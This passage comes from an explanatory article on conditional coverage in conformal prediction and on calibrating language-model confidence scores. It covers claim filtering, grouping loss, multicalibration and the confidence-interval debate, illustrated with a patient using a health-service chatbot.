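Groups can overlap with this method, but not with separate thresholds. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 separate groups, but this method needs only 11 numbers. The guarantee is weaker as a result. For the older patient, it ensures 90% coverage among people with rare diseases and 90% among people over 65, but not necessarily among people over 65 with rare diseases.

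For each group G on a list of m groups, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)).

With 2,000 calibration questions and ten groups, a group with a 20% share has coverage between 90% and 92.5%. For a group with a 1% share, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the group's prediction sets may be much larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 90% in each group. Both results are averages over possible sets of calibration questions.

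The same guarantee protects against changes in the mix of questions. If coverage had been 90% in both groups, the charity's recommendation would not have lowered the overall rate. To reweight the calibration questions, the developer must know or estimate the shift, whereas this method covers every shift in the chosen class at once. For very flexible classes, exact coverage is again impossible, but the method can estimate its coverage under each shift.

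The developer still has to choose the class. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) proposes grouping cases by how likely ordinary conformal prediction is to fail on them. It uses the classifier's confidence and a "trust score", which compares the distance to the nearest training example with a different label to the distance to the nearest example with the predicted label. A confident prediction with a low trust score is a warning sign. On clinical photographs of skin conditions, the method improved coverage across skin types without using skin-type labels.

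A patient belongs to many groups at once, and each can have a different rate. Choosing which rate to quote her is called the reference class problem.

### Filtering claims according to the question

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applies this approach to the claim filter of Mohri and Hashimoto, which deletes doubtful claims from an answer. It replaces the original filter's single threshold for all questions with one that depends on features of the question and the answer.

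They tested the difference on 8,516 short biographies by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, aiming to leave at most three false claims in each. They grouped the biographies by the subject's Wikipedia page views. With a single threshold, the success rate varied with the subject's popularity. With the adjusted thresholds, it was close to the target for every group, from pages with over a million views in a month to pages with fewer than 100. The filter achieved this by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. Similarly, someone with a rare disease would probably get a more reliable answer that contains fewer claims.

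Two further changes let the system keep more claims. The researchers combined four existing claim-scoring methods and tuned the combination to keep as many claims as possible. On several thousand medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. They also let the target vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost all of it. When the system aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims, it gave guarantees between 50% and 85%, which closely matched the measured success rates.

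A varying level is less misleading than a fixed label, but 63% means that more than one such answer in three contains an unsupported claim. Noh and colleagues object that adaptive levels don't suit high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee. "Unsupported" here means only that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged a claim to be unsupported by a reference answer, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

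### Thresholds that follow the difficulty of the question

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, use the same regression for sets of sampled answers. Their method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), works as follows:

1. A language model produces several answers to each question, and a separate model, the verifier, gives each answer a score. Lower scores are better.
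2. For each calibration question, the developer records the best score among the correct answers.
3. Quantile regression predicts a high percentile of these scores from features of the question, such as its apparent difficulty.
4. For a new question, the prediction becomes the threshold, and the system returns every sampled answer within it.

Harder questions get looser thresholds. The test on grade-school mathematics used Llama 3 8B, with five answers per question and a target of 95%. Difficulty was the average verifier score of the five answers, and the threshold was a quadratic function of that average. The researchers then divided the test questions into five equal groups by difficulty.

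| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worst group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of top answers (here one) | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One threshold for all questions | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Fitted threshold without the conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.01 |
| CFC | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| CFC with a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

Compared with a single threshold, CFC raised coverage in the worst group by almost nine points and halved the size of the sets. Part of the reduction in size comes from an extra step that shortens the set after the threshold is applied. The version with a safety margin omits this step, and its sets are almost as large as those from a single threshold. The simplest method, returning one answer per question, had higher overall coverage than CFC. Its coverage in the worst group was only two points lower, a gap no larger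 than CFC's variation between random splits of the data.

Even with CFC, the worst group's miss rate was 11.5% instead of 5%. This is consistent with the theorem, because CFC's guarantee applies to weightings that are quadratic functions of difficulty, and a group with sharp boundaries is not one of them. On a set of trivia questions, the researchers built the threshold from the same two groups they later tested. Against a target of 75%, coverage in the worse group was 56.7% with a single threshold and 74.6% with CFC plus the safety margin. A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular group should therefore include that group in the regression.

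The safety margin comes with a formal guarantee under some extra assumptions. Like other guarantees for a single calibration, it holds with high probability over the draw of the calibration set, but it still applies to the average over all questions.

### Limiting how uneven coverage can be

A developer who doesn't want to name particular groups can limit the overall variation in miss rates. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the input and limit the average of its square. This penalises high miss rates more heavily than marginal coverage does, which limits only the average miss rate.

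In the health service, the miss rate is 5% for routine questions and 30% for rare-disease ones. The average miss rate is 10%, but the average squared miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.02, whose square root is about 14%. The service would therefore fail a 10% limit on that square root and would have to raise its threshold.

Ordinary data has only one outcome per input, so it can't be used to estimate the average squared chance of a miss for exact inputs. A 10% chance of a miss on every input looks the same as certain misses on a tenth of the inputs. With two outcomes per input, both would be misses 1% of the time in the first scenario and 10% of the time in the second. Lee and Ren create something similar by picking random points among the inputs and assigning two calibration cases to each. A pair gets more weight if both cases are close to the point. They then set the threshold so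 that, with a 10% limit, pairs with two misses make up at most 1% of the total weight.

With a 10% limit, the result ensures that at most a quarter of neighbourhoods have a miss rate of 20% or more, while an ordinary marginal guarantee allows up to half. Controlling the average cube of the miss rate would lower the maximum to an eighth, but it needs far more data.

In a simulation with an 80% coverage target, Lee and Ren made the outcomes five times as variable in one part of the range. Split conformal prediction with a crude nonconformity score gave intervals of the same width everywhere, and they missed the true outcome too often in the variable part. The new method widened all the intervals. With a score that already reflected the variability, both methods gave similar intervals and fairly even coverage. Improving the score may therefore help the patient more than a stronger guarantee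 would. She also can't learn from the guarantee whether her question is in a neighbourhood where coverage is poor.

### Measuring how uneven coverage is

Whatever method the developer uses, test data can show whether coverage varies. The usual check is to divide the test questions into groups and compare their coverage, but this can miss variation within the groups.

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, check whether coverage is even across inputs by training a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set will contain the right answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, no classifier can beat the constant prediction of 90%, so a classifier that beats it on fresh data is evidence that coverage is uneven.

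Their recommended measure estimates the average distance between actual coverage and the target. The classifier only has to predict whether coverage for a question is above or below 90%. If it predicts "above", it scores 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a miss, and the signs are reversed if it predicts "below". In the health service, a classifier that predicts "above" for the 800 routine questions scores 760 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.9 = 40. Predicting "below" for the 200 rare-disease questions scores 60 × 0.9 − 140 × 0.1 = 40. The total is 80 over 1,000 questions, an average of 0.08, or 8 percentage points. This equals the true average distance, since coverage is 5 points too high for 80% of questions and 20 points too low for the rest.

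Braun and colleagues compared their measure with older ones on artificial data in which only one of eight features affected the difficulty. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage differed from the 90% target by 9.8 points on average. Their measure estimated this gap at 9.1 points from 1,500 test cases. A common measure based on automatically formed clusters gave 1.6 points, hardly more than the 1.4 points it gave for ideal sets with exactly 90% coverage everywhere. Another measure, which searches for the slice of the data with the worst coverage, wrongly put that coverage at 79% for the ideal sets.

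The new measure can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out, because a weak classifier finds less variation than there is. On average, the result is therefore a lower bound. The experiments used tables of numbers and categories. For text, the researchers recommend a strong classifier but did not test one.

They also suggest using the classifier's prediction for an individual question. The patient's set would stay the same, but the label under it would change from 90% to something like 70%. The new figure is a confidence score for the set, with no coverage guarantee, and she can rely on it only as far as it is calibrated.

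## Reading the confidence score attached to an answer

A patient learns nothing specific to her question from a service that prints "90%" under every reply. The service could instead give each answer its own confidence score, such as 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the next. How much she learns from that score depends on how the developer produced it and what calibration establishes.

### Where scores come from

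Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. A developer can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a score, for example by multiplying them. The score measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording, not how likely the answer is to be right. If a model nearly always answered either "Drug A is safe for you" or "You can safely take drug A", each might still score low because the probability would be split between them. Many commercial providers also hide these probabilities.

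The simplest alternative is for the developer to ask the model, in the prompt, for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and nothing ensures that it matches the model's success rate.

Developers can also use agreement among repeated answers as the confidence score. They group the answers by meaning, as Mouzouni did, and take the share in the largest group. A wrong answer therefore gets a score of 1 if the model gives it every time.

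Raw scores are usually too high, and a calibration set can help correct them. *Temperature scaling* chooses the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the labelled answers. A temperature of 2 changes option probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to about 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07. *Isotonic regression* works with any kind of score. It replaces each score with the success rate of calibration answers that had similar scores, and never gives a higher old score a lower new one. If answers scored around 0.95 were right 70% of the time, their new score is 0.70.

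Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that corrections to confidence scores perform poorly when the questions change after calibration. They also found that further training can make the raw scores worse. In two image models and the language model Llama 3 8B, calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

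### Calibration error and the Brier score

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far scores are from success rates. The developer sorts answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average score in the bin|.

Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.6 and 70 are right. If each group is its own bin, both bins are off by 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1. If all 200 answers are in one bin, the average score and the success rate are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins.

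The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer scored 0.9 contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower is better, and the Brier score for the 200 answers is 0.195.

If an answer has a true chance q of being right and a score of p, the expected squared difference is

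q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true chance gives the best expected result. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The second term doesn't depend on the confidence score, so a poor Brier score can result from inaccurate confidence scores or from unpredictable outcomes.

### Perfect calibration without information

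The health service's scores would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, whether it printed 0.90 on everything or 0.95 on routine answers and 0.70 on rare-disease ones. The Brier score would differ, at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the constant score and 0.08 for the separate scores.

Researchers also report the *AUROC* to detect uninformative scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score gives 0.5. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 30 billion parameters to state its confidence before answering mathematics problems. One training method produced scores that were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.023, but almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.508.

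To use a constant score, the developer has to know the average accuracy. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) describes the result and the problem it solved. Each day, a forecaster announces the probability of some event and then learns whether it happened. Oakes had shown that an opponent can make the forecasts miscalibrated if the forecaster doesn't randomise. The opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevents it otherwise.

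Foster and Vohra's forecaster picks each number partly at random. The opponent may know the method and the odds, but not which number the forecaster will pick. Suppose the forecaster uses multiples of 0.1. On days with a forecast of 0.4, the event has happened 3 more times than forecast, and on days with a forecast of 0.5, it has happened 3 fewer times than forecast. The total imbalance is 6. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.5.

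| Next outcome | Imbalance if the forecast is 0.4 | Imbalance if the forecast is 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.05 |
| Event doesn't happen | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.05 |

Whatever the opponent does, the expected imbalance grows by only 0.05, and a finer grid of forecasts reduces this growth. If the two imbalances are unequal, a biased coin achieves the same result. Unless some forecast is already in balance, a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts always exists, because the event can't happen less often than a forecast of 0 or more often than a forecast of 1, so the errors must change sign somewhere in between. V'yugin proved that a fixed grid leaves some error. If forecasts are always at least Δ apart, an opponent can keep forcing average errors of about Δ/4, which is 0.0025 for multiples of 0.01.

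A forecaster can be well calibrated using only a record of its own past errors, without any knowledge of the events it forecasts. A good calibration record therefore doesn't show that the scores contain information about individual cases.

### The grouping loss

Suppose 100 answers all have a score of 0.8. Half come from a kind of question that the model always gets right, and half from a kind that it gets right 60% of the time. Then 50 + 30 = 80 answers are right, so calibration is perfect, but none of the answers has an 80% chance of being right. The score is 0.2 too low for half of them and 0.2 too high for the other half. The average squared error, 0.04, is the *grouping loss*.

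It is one of three parts of the Brier score. Let S be the score, C the success rate among all answers with that score, and Q the true chance for an individual case. By the formula above, the expected Brier score is the average of (S − Q)² plus the average of Q(1 − Q). Now write S − Q as (S − C) + (C − Q). Among answers with the same score, S − C is constant and C − Q averages to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square the sum and take the average:

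Brier score = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the *irreducible loss*, which remains even with perfect scores. In the example they are 0, 0.04 and 0.12, for a total of 0.16. Averaging the loss over the answers gives the same result, with 0.04 for each of the 80 right answers and 0.64 for each of the 20 wrong ones.

Isotonic regression can remove the calibration loss but not the grouping loss. It uses only the score, so answers with the same score before the correction still have the same score after it.

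The split between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on how precisely we describe a case. Suppose Q is the chance that one particular written answer is right, and the question has a single right answer. Then Q is 0 or 1, so the irreducible loss is zero and the grouping loss for the 100 answers is the full 0.16.

### Grouping loss in image and language models

Nobody can observe Q directly, so *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a minimum for the grouping loss. It takes cases with similar scores, uses a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) to split them into regions with different success rates, and measures those rates on fresh data. If cases scored 0.7 split evenly into one region with a 60% success rate and another with 80%, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It could be higher because the method misses differences within each region.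 The paper also subtracts the differences expected from chance and from putting unequal scores in the same bin. Its version of the Brier score adds up the errors for every possible class, which doubles the figures for yes-or-no outcomes, so the 0.04 above would become 0.08.

The researchers tested 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. On 30,000 unusual images, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, most had substantial grouping loss, even after isotonic regression. One corrected model looked calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The classifiers had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. The researchers also found grouping loss in a text classifier on five topics that were new to it, but no evidence of any on the five topics in its training data.

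Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended this work to language models of the time. They asked for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs, with about 10,000 questions of each type. When they scored Mistral 7B's birth-year answers by agreement among samples, calibration looked good overall. It was satisfactory for questions about Americans and French people, but very poor for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people. Despite the good overall calibration, the score would probably have been unreliable for a user asking about someone from India.

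For questions about composers, with confidence percentages stated by Mistral 7B, ordinary isotonic regression removed nearly all of the calibration loss but reduced the grouping loss only from 9.55 to 9.13 in the paper's units. The researchers then divided the questions into eight subgroups with a decision tree and fitted a separate correction to each, which cut the grouping loss to 0.89. Correcting subgroups separately had no advantage on longer, open-ended answers.

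### How well calibrated stated percentages are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models in a study published in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

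The last column below shows the Brier score each would have had by always stating its own average accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
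| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The percentages from Claude Opus 4.6 were clearly informative, since its Brier score was far lower than it would have been had the model given the same percentage every time. The percentages from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worse than a constant percentage would have, and most were either near 25% or above 80%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also one of the newer models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

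ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with random guessing at a stated 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 did worse than that. This is a demanding standard for a model of middling accuracy, because a guesser who correctly reports a low chance of success gets a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the standard, but its percentages were still more useful than a constant.

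Calibration errors also varied with the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial reasoning and words from books, but slightly underconfident about the unknowable facts. There were only 50 questions of each type, and newer models are now available, so these results are better evidence of how much calibration varies than of how well the current leading models are calibrated.

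### Scores for free-text answers

Calibration was much worse in a May 2026 study of open-ended questions. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), PopQA (questions about people and things that are often obscure) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level problems). They sampled 50 answers to each question and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning.

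Using the same samples to choose the most common answer and to score it makes the score too high on average, because that answer may have been the most common partly by chance. The researchers therefore used 25 samples to choose the answer and the other 25 to measure its frequency. The table shows the range across the five models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE of stated percentages | ECE of agreement |
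|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 23–61% | 0.20–0.61 | 0.17–0.51 |
| PopQA | 39–51% | 0.28–0.47 | 0.26–0.47 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5–21% | 0.46–0.81 | 0.44–0.67 |

Agreement had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to stated percentages, because the researchers counted a reply with no readable percentage as 100% confident. Even the best ECE in the table, 0.17, means that scores and success rates differed by 17 percentage points on average.

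Agreement between a model's sampled answers can overstate its accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer made up about 84% of the samples on average, but its accuracy was only 48%. Its stated percentages had a lower ECE, at 0.20, but that was still about three times its ECE on ConfidenceBench. The two tests asked different questions, so the format alone may not explain the gap. Even so, good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that the confidence score attached to a written answer is reliable.

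### Training models to state better percentages

Developers can also train a model to state calibrated percentages. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions and receives a higher reward for right answers and for percentages that match the outcomes.

In June 2026, Finlay and colleagues trained models to state two percentages, one before reasoning about a question and one after answering it. The target for the first was the share of right answers over several attempts at the same question, so it estimates the model's success rate over repeated runs. The second refers to the particular answer given, and its target was 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. It is still only a score, and the researchers could check its calibration only over many answers.

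They trained the models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and then tested them on other subjects. These are the results for the second percentage from the 30-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
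| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved on all four tests and carried over almost completely to GPQA. On SimpleQA, where the model was nearly always wrong, the ECE was still 0.399. The Brier score there was 0.214, whereas always stating 5% confidence would have given about 0.05. The mathematics result may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which stage of training to report.

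Swapping the two targets worsened calibration most on unfamiliar subjects, raising the ECE on GPQA from 0.025 to 0.143. For a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the swap made almost no difference in mathematics but again worsened calibration on the other three tests.

One obstacle to such training is that models rarely state low percentages. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a score below 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards only the percentages that a model produces, so it has few chances to reinforce low ones. After training with a common method, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

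To fix this, the researchers first trained the model on examples with an even spread of confidence percentages. With the same reinforcement learning method, this lowered the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. Calibration also improved with the other four methods, but with every method it remained worse on other subjects than on mathematics, or about equal at best. A patient's unusual question is more likely to fall outside the training data, where the confidence score is least reliable.

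### Calibration within many groups at once

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduces the grouping loss by requiring calibration within every group on a list as well as overall. For each group G and each score s,

P(right | S = s and the question is in G) ≈ s.

The groups may overlap, so the list could include questions about rare diseases, about patients over 65 and about painkillers. If the list includes the two kinds of question in the example of 100 answers scored 0.8, the score fails the test for both. To pass, the scores have to become 1.0 for one kind and 0.6 for the other, which removes the grouping loss of 0.04.

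To make scores match success rates within groups, a developer can run a program that finds a group and a score where the success rate differs from the score, changes those scores to the success rate, and repeats. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the squared gap. For example, moving the always-right half from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers it by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. The Brier score starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so if each correction closes a gap of at least 0.1 for at least 1% of answers, there can be no more than 10,000 corrections.

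The limits on group coverage apply here too. Each combination of group and score needs enough labelled answers. Calibration for a combination of traits is guaranteed only if that combination is on the list. Two models can pass the same test and still give her answer different scores.

### Why nobody can verify calibration for each individual

A developer cannot put a group on the list if its defining feature is missing from the data, perhaps for privacy reasons. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, therefore asked whether a forecaster could be calibrated for every individual. They studied forecasts of numbers, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Each forecast is a probability distribution. It is calibrated for one patient if her outcome would fall below the forecast's median half the time, below its 10th percentile 10%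 of the time, and so on.

They proved that no test on a finite dataset can verify this for a *deterministic* forecaster, one that always gives the same forecast for the same input. The result assumes that exact inputs practically never repeat. Each patient's outcome might vary at random exactly as forecast, or it might have been fixed in advance by a draw from the same distribution. The dataset contains only one outcome per patient, so it would look the same either way.

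Suppose the forecaster passes a test 95% of the time in the first world. The second world has one version for each way the advance draws could have turned out. Averaged over these versions, the forecaster also passes 95% of the time, so in at least one version it passes at least that often. In that version, though, the forecaster is badly miscalibrated for everyone. For example, a patient whose outcome is always at her forecast's 30th percentile is below the median every time instead of half the time. The error for a fixed outcome is at least 0.25 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible.

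The same reasoning applies to confidence scores for answers that are either right or wrong. With only one outcome per question, we can't tell whether the model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly or was bound to get 80% of them right and the rest wrong.

Zhao and colleagues got around the result by making the forecast random. Their forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and aims to produce a distribution that puts the true outcome at percentile r. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is certain to fall by 12 points. The forecast median might be 10 on one run and 14 on the next, but over many runs it would be below 12 half the time. A deterministic forecaster with a median of 10 would be too low every time. The developer can check the randomised version on finite data, because each known outcome's percentile can be compared directly with r.

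This training lowered the calibration error for the worst-affected groups in data on crime rates in American communities, without anyone naming the groups in advance, but it made the forecasts less precise. In a simulation of a bank that approved customers using predicted creditworthiness, the randomised forecasts did worse than ordinary ones when customers applied at random, but better when customers applied because they expected the bank to overrate them.

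A forecaster can achieve individual calibration in this sense by ignoring all information about the patient and producing distributions too vague to use, so the researchers also had to reward precision. The method works best when the outcome is almost certain given the input and the uncertainty comes from the model. Most importantly for the patient, the probability describes the forecaster's random draws, so she may get a different forecast if she asks again. Averaging many forecasts to get a stable one destroys the calibration.

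## Whether a long-run rate is the probability that this answer is right

Data can't show whether a confidence score is correct for one individual, but the patient might still use a known rate as her own probability. If 90% of the health service's replies contain the right answer, she may conclude that hers has a 90% chance of containing it. Statisticians have argued about this inference since the 1930s, mostly over confidence intervals, the ranges they report for unknown quantities such as a drug's average effect.

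### Neyman's refusal

Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, did not accept that a procedure's long-run success rate is the probability that a particular interval is right. In his theory, a researcher collects data, computes two limits by a fixed procedure, and states that the true value lies between them. With a 95% procedure, 95% of such statements are true in the long run. But once the limits are, say, 8 and 14, nothing random remains, because the true value is a fixed number that either lies between them or doesn't. Neyman considered in 1937 whether the true value then has a 95% probability of lying between the limits, and wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). In 1941 he added that researchers don't have to believe that the interval contains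 the value, only decide to behave as if it did.

A long-run rate suits a laboratory that issues thousands of intervals and wants to limit its errors, but it offers little to someone with one interval. When Neyman presented confidence intervals in 1934, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the value lay within these particular limits, and thought nobody could work that out without first judging how likely the possible values were.

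### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues call it the "fundamental confidence fallacy" to treat the long-run rate as the probability that one particular interval is right. In their main example, adapted from older statistical work, rescuers need to locate the hatch at the exact middle of a 10-metre submarine. Two bubbles rise independently, each equally likely to come from any point along the hull. The rescuers use the stretch between the bubbles as their interval for the hatch. The interval contains the hatch when one bubble comes from each side, which happens half the time, so its coverage is 50% wherever the submarine is.

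But the rescuers can see how far apart the bubbles are. If the distance is more than 5 metres, the bubbles must have come from opposite sides, and the interval certainly contains the hatch. If it is 1 metre, the hatch could be anywhere in a 9-metre stretch, since it must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, and the interval takes up only 1 metre of that. Over many pairs of bubbles 1 metre apart, the interval contains the hatch one time in nine. For any distance d up to 5 metres,

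coverage = d / (10 − d).

| Distance between bubbles | Length of possible hatch positions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 5% |
| 1 m | 9 m | 11% |
| 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 33% |
| 4 m | 6 m | 67% |
| More than 5 m | Less than 5 m | 100% |

A quarter of all pairs are more than 5 metres apart, and their intervals always contain the hatch. The intervals from the other three quarters contain it a third of the time, so the overall rate is 50%. The narrowest intervals look the most precise but are the least likely to contain the hatch.

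Comparing procedures leads to another problem. Suppose the bubbles are 0.5 metres apart, and two more statisticians use procedures with 50% coverage. One always gives an interval 2.9 metres wide, and the other gives the middle half of the possible positions, which is 4.75 metres wide. All three intervals have the same midpoint, so the shortest lies inside the other two. If each had a 50% chance of containing the hatch, the hatch would have no chance of being inside the longest interval but outside the shortest, even though that region covers almost half of the possible positions.

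### Relevant subsets and betting

Bubbles 1 metre apart are an example of a *relevant subset*, a recognisable set of data outcomes on which coverage differs from its stated level, whatever the true value. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that such subsets matter for any conclusion about the case at hand. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, give a formal definition. If γ is the stated coverage and θ the unknown value, a feature R of the data is relevant when, for some fixed ε above zero, either

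P(θ in the interval | R) ≥ γ + ε for every θ,

or the same probability is at most γ − ε for every θ. The words "for every θ" exclude a trivial case. Someone who takes the whole dataset into account gets a coverage of 0 or 1, but can't tell which without knowing θ.

A relevant subset lets others profit from anyone who treats the stated rate as a fair price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the interval contains the hatch, and you will buy or sell tickets at 50 cents however far apart the bubbles are. When they are 6 metres apart, I buy a ticket from you and am certain to collect $1. When they are 1 metre apart, I sell you a ticket. I could lose that bet, but I gain 39 cents on average.

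Pawitan and colleagues add a betting market of well-informed players. These players would price the ticket at 11 cents when the bubbles are 1 metre apart, so I could buy one there, sell it to you for 50 cents, and keep 39 cents whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss a *Dutch Book*. Pawitan and colleagues propose that a confidence level applies to an observed interval if nobody can make a Dutch Book against a person who uses that level as a price.

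They prove that this protection exists, under some technical conditions, when the confidence level reflects all the information in the data about the unknown value. For example, if a single measurement has a normally distributed error of known spread, the usual 95% interval around it has no relevant subset, so on their view a person may be 95% confident in that interval.

If a procedure ignores useful information, the remedy is to use it. In one of their examples, θ is an unknown whole number, and two numbers are drawn independently from θ − 1, θ and θ + 1, each equally likely. The interval from the smaller to the larger contains θ unless both are θ − 1 or both are θ + 1, so its coverage is 7/9, or 78%. But if the numbers are 3 and 5, θ must be 4, and if both are 3, there is only a one in three chance that θ is 3. Once we account for the gap between the numbers, no relevant subset remains,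 and the right confidence is 100% for the first pair and 33% for the second, rather than 78% for both.

This gives a workable answer to Bowley, but only for someone who knows the probability model that produced the data. It also assumes that the market price of a settled but unknown fact is its conditional frequency. A strict follower of Neyman could accept the mathematics and still deny that the price is a probability for this interval.

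### The stated rate as a forecast

Lee (2026) argues in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that Neyman's position is too strict even for frequentists. Suppose a flu test detects 75% of people who have flu and wrongly flags 2% of those who don't, and 10% of a clinic's patients have flu. Of 1,000 patients, 75 with flu and 18 without it test positive, so 81% of those who test positive have flu. A doctor can use that figure even though each patient already has flu or doesn't. Lee argues that anyone who refuses to give a probability for one interval because the facts are settled should refuse here too. They would also struggle to estimate how many of 1,000 intervals they had just computed contained the true value.

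The analogy is imperfect, because flu varies from patient to patient while Neyman's unknown value is a single fixed number. Lee argues more generally that the same model supports several probabilities for one event, depending on the information we use. If we use only the information that a 95% procedure produced the interval, the probability is 95%. If we use everything, including the unknown value, it is 0 or 1. In the submarine example, using only the distance between the bubbles gives a probability in between.

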